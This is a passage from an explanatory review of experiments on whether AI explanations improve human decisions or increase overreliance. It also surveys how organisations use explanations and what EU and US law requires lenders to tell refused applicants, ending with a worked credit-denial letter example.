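Bansal and colleagues wanted a fairer test, in which people could not do well by simply agreeing with the AI. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, to classify beer or book reviews as positive or negative, or to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). They chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was usually a set of highlighted words chosen with LIME, and for logic questions it was a short argument written by an expert.

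On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of that answer. The explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in any of the three tasks.

When Bansal and colleagues separated the cases by whether the AI was right, they found that explaining its answers did affect people's accuracy on beer reviews and logic questions. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. This happened on the logic questions even though experts had written the explanations, so the poor quality of automatic explanations was not the only cause.

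Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a review, people who saw an explanation of its answer did about 5% better than people who saw only its confidence. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, the explanations were safer here because participants already knew enough to reject bad ones.

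Experts can also accept explanations too readily. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company as they examined a model that predicted incomes. Some used SHAP and others an additive model. The researchers had planted or chosen six common problems for them to find. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age.

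Only 4 of the 11 participants questioned the jump. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any expression of confusion or suspicion as finding a problem. Participants still rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Every participant had one of the tools, so the study can't show whether they would have found fewer problems without it.

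Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the labels rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. People who saw these charts had less confidence in the model than people who saw the correct ones, which suggests that they paid some attention to the content. But both groups considered the model equally ready for use. Users of the additive model read their charts more accurately than users of SHAP.

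### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. In many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task alone, so participants had little reason to check it. For example, someone who has to read a whole passage to check an argument about it might as well answer the question without the argument. This would explain these results without assuming that people are careless and will trust anything that looks like a reason.

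They tested this account in five maze experiments with 731 people. The AI recommended one of four exits and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so participants could find the mistake by following the path.

In mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the highlighted path did not reduce overreliance, presumably because people could easily solve the maze themselves. It also made no clear difference in 25 by 25 mazes. In the hardest mazes, which were 50 by 50, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall than people who saw only the recommended exit.

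The format of the explanation also mattered. When the AI gave the same path as written directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong answers about as much as they did with no explanation. Following a long list of directions through a maze is nearly as tiring as solving it. When the researchers instead coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, participants caught every wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people reject bad advice when they can easily see that it is bad.

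Overreliance also fell when the bonus for each correct answer rose from 1 cent to 50 cents. If an AI is wrong on one maze in five, a perfect check adds an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate but only 0.2 cents at the lower one, so at the lower rate it is reasonable not to spend a minute checking for walls.

The mazes are unusually favourable to explanations, because the path fully justifies the answer and everything needed to check it is on the screen. A loan officer can't tell from an application whether the applicant will default, and a SHAP chart showing that income added 15 points to the applicant's risk doesn't help her find out. She might notice that the model used an income of £3,000 when the payslip shows £30,000. The chart makes this kind of mistake easier to check for, because it directs her to a figure she can compare with a document.

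### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another way to reduce overreliance is to change when people see the advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but failed to recognise the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it.

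When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion from the start accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for the groups that had a delay or an extra step. Those groups also found the right ingredient more often, 27% of the time compared with 8%. People without AI found it 49% of the time in the same meals, so when the AI was wrong, even the better designs left people worse off than having no AI.

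These designs also did not improve accuracy across all meals, which was 57%, compared with 56% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, these figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. People who thought for themselves rejected some good advice as well as bad advice. This trade-off may be worthwhile in a hospital, where following bad advice can be much worse than ignoring good advice.

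Participants tended to prefer and trust the designs that protected them least from the AI's mistakes, so a company that chose a design by asking staff which they liked would probably pick the wrong one. When the AI was wrong, only people who enjoy demanding mental work improved significantly on the complete decision, which included choosing the best replacement.

The flat-price experiments provide some support for having people think before they see a model's answer. In the third experiment, people estimated all the prices before they saw any model. Those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than participants did in the first two experiments. They had already looked at the flat with three bathrooms, so they were presumably more likely to remember that it was odd.

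### Pooled results

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples.

People working with AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either comparison.

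Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to how people and AI divide the work, which goes somewhat further than the evidence supports. Their analysis compares experiments with and without explanations, but these also differed in tasks, participants and AI systems. If explanations help in some tasks and do harm in others, the average effect could be near zero even if the choice of explanation matters a great deal. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues are better evidence on this point because they varied the explanation within the same task.

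A clearer result is that the benefit of combining people with AI depends on how good the people are at the task. The combination beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were better than the AI, but it did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People identifying birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, while people detecting fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was below the AI's own score. People who are good at a task seem to be better at judging when to overrule the AI.

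The most recent meta-analysis covers generative AI and reaches a different result on explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and read the studies, and pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.35. People gained more from AI when it provided an explanation (p = 0.002).

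This result is encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the explanations caused the gain. The 2026 analysis compares different experiments, and its authors call this part exploratory. They tested many factors without adjusting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may have differed from those without in other ways. For example, people gained more from AI that outperformed them, and explanations that simply made people agree with such an AI would also improve their results. Because the gain was measured against people working alone, it could reflect either understanding or persuasion.

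The two analyses also cover different kinds of explanation. The 2024 experiments mostly used older AI, whose explanations were often charts or highlighted words. A language model can instead write an argument that contains facts or steps the reader needs. The reader might learn from it how to solve a problem without learning anything about how the model works.

### Explanations written by language models

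Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the same general kind of explanation can fail in one task and succeed in another. In the first of their three experiments, 27 people solved visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern was missing. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw either a written explanation or a heatmap of the important areas:

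| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation increased their confidence but not their accuracy. A second experiment with 100 people found no significant differences between showing people the AI's answer alone and adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities.

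The third experiment used LSAT questions and had 80 participants, 20 in each group. The AI was right on 60% of the questions. People who saw only its answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw an explanation by ChatGPT-5 got 72.5%. They accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and also replaced more of its wrong answers with the right one (47.5% compared with 27.5%). Together, these two rates account for their score:

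0.6 × 89.2% + 0.4 × 47.5% ≈ 72.5%

Explanations are supposed to produce this pattern, and it is hard to attribute to persuasion alone, because explanations that merely persuaded people would have left more of the wrong answers uncorrected. However, the groups were small, and people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

The effort needed to check an explanation may explain the difference between the two tasks. Readers can check each step of a written argument about a logic question against sentences on the same page. With a visual pattern, they have to match the written description to shapes, much like following written directions through a maze. But effort doesn't explain everything, because people given expert explanations from Bansal and colleagues' study scored only 55.5% on the logic questions.

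Explanations are least useful to people who can't check them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people with a high school education difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They had to judge whether a language model's answer was right, and half of the answers were wrong. Each group had 25 people. The published scores imply these rates:

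| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The model's reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides really help. Their figures support this only weakly. People who read the model's reasoning accepted many more correct answers but hardly any more wrong ones, and made as many right judgements as people who saw both sides. With about 100 wrong answers per group, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. The figures show more clearly that none of the explanations helped much,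 since tossing a coin would give 50% right judgements.

Giving people evidence to check answers against seems to help more than explanations alone. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect, while sources they could verify reduced overreliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants checked factual claims with the evidence documents readily available. Explanations did not increase overreliance, and participants often used the evidence to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

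Withholding the AI's verdict may also help. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who worked alone with raters who received several kinds of AI help. When the AI was wrong, showing its evidence, reasoning and verdict together cut the odds of a correct rating by more than half. Raters who had AI help without the verdict did somewhat worse than those working alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Raters who see only the evidence have to reach their own conclusion, which is similar to making people think before they see the advice.

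In some tasks, explanations can do little to help people check a prediction. *From Text to Trust* (2025) tested analyses written by a language model on two tasks: predicting people's income and predicting whether offenders would reoffend. The analyses did not significantly change accuracy or reliance in either task. A participant who reads that someone has two previous convictions still can't check whether that person will commit another crime, just as a loan officer can't check whether a borrower will default.

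### What happens with clinicians

The evidence is mixed on whether clinicians, who know much more about their work than crowd workers know about entrance exams, are better at rejecting bad explanations. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies of clinicians, found that their performance fell substantially when the AI gave wrong recommendations. Explanations often increased trust in effective systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, but they occasionally made clinicians accept more incorrect advice. More experienced clinicians trusted AI less, which makes sense because they have less to gain from it. Individual clinicians often could not reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

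A review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reports more positive results. Of 34 studies that measured clinical decisions, 23 reported better diagnostic performance and four found no significant change. Of 33 that assessed trust or confidence, 24 reported an increase.

These counts probably overstate what explanations contribute. Many of the studies compared clinicians before and after they had help, so the gain can include the effect of the AI's answer as well as the explanation. In one study, accuracy in diagnosing neurosurgical cases rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI assistance that included saliency maps. Measuring what the maps added would require a group of clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis without them. The counts also ignore the size of the gain, so a rise of two percentage points counts as much as a rise of twenty.

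Clinicians' opinions can't replace this comparison. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* describes a study of AI treatment recommendations for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians rated the AI as more useful, and felt more confident, when it showed which patient features its recommendation was based on. In the visual puzzles, explanations also raised people's confidence but did not improve their accuracy.

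Explanations can also help people without medical training. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, such people interpreted radiology reports with an AI's help. In some tasks, their first judgement and the AI's answer were both wrong, but they switched to the right answer after seeing the AI's explanation. A weak explanation can make a wrong answer easier to spot if the reader can check the explanation against the report.

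### Crowd workers and artificial tasks

Researchers use crowd workers largely because professionals are expensive and hard to recruit. Buçinca and colleagues therefore chose a task about meals, since anyone can have a view on what is in a salad. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) used data on home equity loans, like the one in the refused homeowner example, but presented the applications as requests for a higher credit card limit because participants knew more about credit cards. Such changes make an experiment feasible, but the participants still lack a loan officer's knowledge of which applications look wrong.

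Using crowd workers in experiments could bias the results in either direction. A crowd worker who earns a few cents per answer has less reason to check than a doctor who could harm a patient, but a doctor with a full waiting room may have less time. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowd workers gained less from AI than other participants, so experiments on them may understate what AI help can achieve. But the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had the relevant expertise and still missed most of the planted problems.

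Most of these experiments also last less than an hour. Over months, a loan officer could learn that the model misjudges recent immigrants and start to ignore its explanations for them, or she could stop reading the explanations altogether. A single session can't show which would happen, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their pooled results don't cover long-term effects on learning or skill.

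The error rates are also artificial. Cohen and colleagues selected questions so that the AI was wrong 40% of the time, and Palod and colleagues used 50%. This is sensible for studying overreliance, because participants need mistakes to catch. A participant sees four mistakes in ten questions at a 40% error rate, but would need about 400 questions to see four at a 1% error rate. After a few hundred correct answers, the participant would have much less reason to keep checking.

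## Explanations inside organisations and for people affected by decisions

In companies, managers and engineers decide who sees an explanation, and the main study of their choices found that they mostly kept explanations to themselves. The explanation a refused customer gets depends largely on what the law requires.

### Who sees explanations at work

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019). Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation methods. The other 30 or so, from about 20 organisations, described how their teams used them.

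Engineers and data scientists used explanations most, usually to check a model before launch. Of the eight uses that Bhatt and colleagues summarise, five served engineers, and the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators. None served borrowers, policyholders or people whose posts a moderator had removed. One organisation wanted to help people correct mistakes in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance scheme, but the listed users were still engineers.

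The interviews suggest several reasons, including that some methods took too long to run while a customer waited and that some could have revealed private information from the training data. One insurer hoped to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premiums, but the calculation was too slow. It also often picked out the same few unusual drivers for everyone, so a typical driver would have been shown people quite unlike her.

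Explanations also often conflicted with what experts believed, and organisations tended to side with the experts. A company that explained credit models for lenders found that LIME gave unexpected results, and it preferred Shapley values. Its clients' risk analysts then checked that the model used the inputs a person would use. Comparing explanations with experts' expectations is a sensible way to catch a bad model, but it is unreliable for choosing an explanation method, since a model may really rely on something odd.

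Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice, and about half were academic or non-profit bodies. They were probably more interested in explaining AI than the average company, which makes it more striking that so few explanations reached the people affected.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of practitioners, finds that since 2023 explainability has increasingly been a deliberate, repeatable practice rather than something individual teams improvise. The review also finds that practitioners may misinterpret or mistrust the results, as the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' experiment did. In one field study it cites, poor records of how a team had constructed a model's inputs made the outputs hard to explain. Without such records, a chart could show that "input 14" added nine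 points, but its readers might not know what input 14 measures.

In the case studies in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026), colleagues combine their expertise to explain an AI system, and a human intermediary passes the explanation on to the people affected. At a bank, for example, a data scientist might calculate the SHAP values, a loan officer might judge whether they make sense, and someone in customer service might write to the applicant. The applicant benefits if one of them spots a mistake, but each can also leave something out.

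Post hoc explanation methods remain common. Of 43 researchers and practitioners who answered a survey in *Position* (2026), 34 used them and 18 used interpretable models, including nine who used both.

It is less clear whether more explanations now reach the people affected. Recent interview studies are small. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), for example, draws on 20 interviews from April to November 2025. Twenty interviews are probably enough to hear most of the views people hold, but not to estimate how many lenders send their customers an explanation.

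### The right to an explanation in EU law

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites earlier research that found law to be one of the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal rules on explanation. In the EU, the oldest current duty to explain comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The duty covers decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. People subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved", and they can usually also request human intervention, give their own view and contest the decision.

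The right applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A lender might buy a credit score from an agency and argue that its own staff made the decision. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in a 2023 case about the German agency SCHUFA that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A bank that rejects everyone with a low score therefore can't avoid the rule by having an employee sign the letter. If a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the right may not apply.

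### The €10 phone contract

The CJEU ruled on what "meaningful information" requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her creditworthiness insufficient.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. It had already given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating it.

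In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient because CK could not understand from it how the agency had arrived at her score. Even if she had known that her age and address counted equally, for instance, she could not have told which of them had worsened her score, or by how much.

The information also seems to have been wrong. It suggested that CK had very good credit standing, while the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

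The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to do so because it considered that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information she needed. The expert's list included her personal data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

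The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required that much. In February 2025, the CJEU answered that CK was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. An agency can't meet this duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, and it can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

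The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The agency might tell her, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one.

The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain the assessment that led to the refusal, including why that assessment differed from the result the company gave CK. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge" the decision, but the judgment doesn't require companies to test whether their customers understand.

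A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret can't just refuse to give one. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. Even if the customer never sees the formula, an official with access to it can check whether the explanation is true.

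### Newer European rules and their dates

The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). Borrowers can ask for a clear explanation of a credit check, human intervention and a review of the decision. These rights apply if the check involves automated processing of personal data, even if a loan officer also took part. The directive doesn't cover loans secured on a home, so the homeowner in the loan example would have to rely on other laws.

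The EU AI Act adds two duties. The first, in Article 13, requires the developer of a high-risk system to give the organisation that uses it the information it needs to interpret the system's output. This could help a bank that buys its credit model and has little information about it beyond the vendor's assurances. But the EU postponed the duty in July 2026. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and access to essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

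Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives its original starting date as 2 August 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* notes that the July amendments changed only the dates they specifically addressed. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the part of the Act that contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A company could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

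Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Górski concludes that it does not apply to credit scoring, because the Consumer Credit Directive already provides that right. Article 86 may matter more to job applicants rejected by an employer with the help of an AI system.

### Reasons for refused credit in the United States

US law has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses a credit application to give the specific, principal reasons. This applies whether the lender uses a neural network or a manual checklist.

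The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. In 2022 it stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if this leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, as ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported. In the second, published in the Federal Register, the CFPB (2024) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons aren't the real ones.

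The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its list *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 guidance documents it withdrew that day, according to NCLC (2025), which advises consumer lawyers on how to keep using them in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the legal duty remains. The official commentary on Regulation B still requires reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders and applicants have lost the regulator's explicit statement that complexity is no defence.

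The CFPB has since changed Regulation B, with effect from 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns refusal notices, so applicants can still learn why a lender refused them. However, one change removes the "effects test", which applicants could use to challenge a practice that unintentionally disadvantaged a protected group. Applicants therefore have fewer ways to use the reasons they receive.

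Colorado will go further from 1 January 2027, when banks there will have to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them a loan and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### From the model to the letter

Suppose the homeowner's bank has to send a US-style notice, and its model uses eight inputs instead of the two in the earlier example. She still scores 75, compared with an average of 50 and a cut-off of 58. SHAP divides the 25-point difference from the average among the inputs, and the bank turns the result into a letter:

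| Input | Points | Reason in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +9 | Delinquent past or present credit obligations with others |
| Income relative to the loan | +7 | Income insufficient for the amount requested |
| Share of card limits in use | +6 | Card balances too high |
| Time at current address | +4 | Length of residence |
| Credit applications in the past six months | +3 | Not mentioned |
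| New accounts in the past year | +3 | Not mentioned |
| Time in current job | −3 | Not mentioned |
| Savings | −4 | Not mentioned |

The bank dropped the two inputs that counted in her favour, kept the four largest of the others and replaced each with a standard phrase. The reasons in the letter are all true, but they leave out much of what the bank knew.

Without the numbers, she can't tell that missed payments counted more than twice as much as her time at the address, or that she was 17 points above the cut-off. The phrase about delinquent obligations comes from the CFPB's sample form, and it could refer to a card payment a week late or a mortgage she stopped paying. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB calls for increased specificity and accuracy on reasons for credit denials* (2023) noted an "enormous difference" between such phrases and the detail the CFPB asked for in its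 second circular.

The list also depends on how the bank groups its inputs. If it combined credit applications and new accounts under "recent borrowing", the two would together add six points. Recent borrowing would then replace length of residence among the four reasons, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed.

Most importantly, she can't learn from the letter how to lower her score. Suppose the bank ran the model on altered applications and found that paying off half her card balances would reduce her score to 56, while a 10% raise would reduce it only to 73. The letter lists income above card balances, so she may concentrate on getting a raise. The bank could prevent this by adding one sentence about how paying off half the balances would change her score, the kind of information the CJEU suggested.

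Putting the numbers back would not solve the problem. The credit company in Bhatt and colleagues' study had a format for telling customers each input's share of the decision, such as "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Here, the homeowner's missed payments would account for 23% of the decision, since they contributed 9 of the 39 points that the inputs added or subtracted. She couldn't work out from that share, or from any SHAP value, how far her score would fall without the missed payments.

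### Whether such reasons are any use

Górski calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with a duty of transparency but the consumer gains nothing of substance. On this view, vague letters are only part of the problem. An applicant who learns that her age contributed 40% towards a refusal still does not know whether the bank was entitled to count it against her. Górski therefore argues that the right to an explanation should include a legal justification of the decision.

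A justification would help applicants challenge an unfair rule, but it can't replace a faithful account of how the model reached its output. A bank could write a good defence of refusing people with low incomes when its model had actually rejected an applicant because of her postcode. She needs to know which factors the model used before she can judge whether the bank's defence is relevant.

Even vague reasons can be useful, because people can act on them without understanding the model. Suppose the credit agency has confused the homeowner with someone of the same name who missed payments. A vague phrase about delinquent obligations would be enough to alert her, because she knows she has always paid on time. If a consumer report contributed to the refusal, the lender must also name the company that supplied it, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny*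 (2026), so she knows where to complain. The second CFPB circular listed helping people catch such errors as one purpose of the notices, along with helping to prevent and identify discrimination.

CK's case supports this argument. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her was brief and apparently wrong, but the Vienna court could compare it with the actual assessment, and the contradiction became part of the case. Her case also shows how much persistence this can take, since the CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found in her favour.

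Brief reasons help applicants much less when the data are correct but the model weighs them badly. If the model scores recent immigrants with ample savings too low, one of them may receive a letter that cites a short credit history. The reason is accurate, so he has no mistake to report. Only someone who can compare many decisions is likely to notice the pattern, so these applicants depend on regulators. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the campaign group Better Markets accused the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US banking regulator, of neglecting fair-lending risks in its AI framework when algorithms refuse credit without clear reasons.

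There seem to be no figures on how often refused applicants ask for an explanation, find an error or get a decision reversed. Lenders could collect them, and they would help to settle the disagreement. If 300 of the 10,000 people a bank refused challenged the reasons, it would matter a great deal whether 5 or 150 succeeded. A low number of challenges would be harder to interpret, because applicants might have found the reasons convincing or not understood them well enough to object. EU and US rates would also not be directly comparable, because US lenders must give reasons to everyone they refuse, while European applicants have to ask for an explanation of their case.
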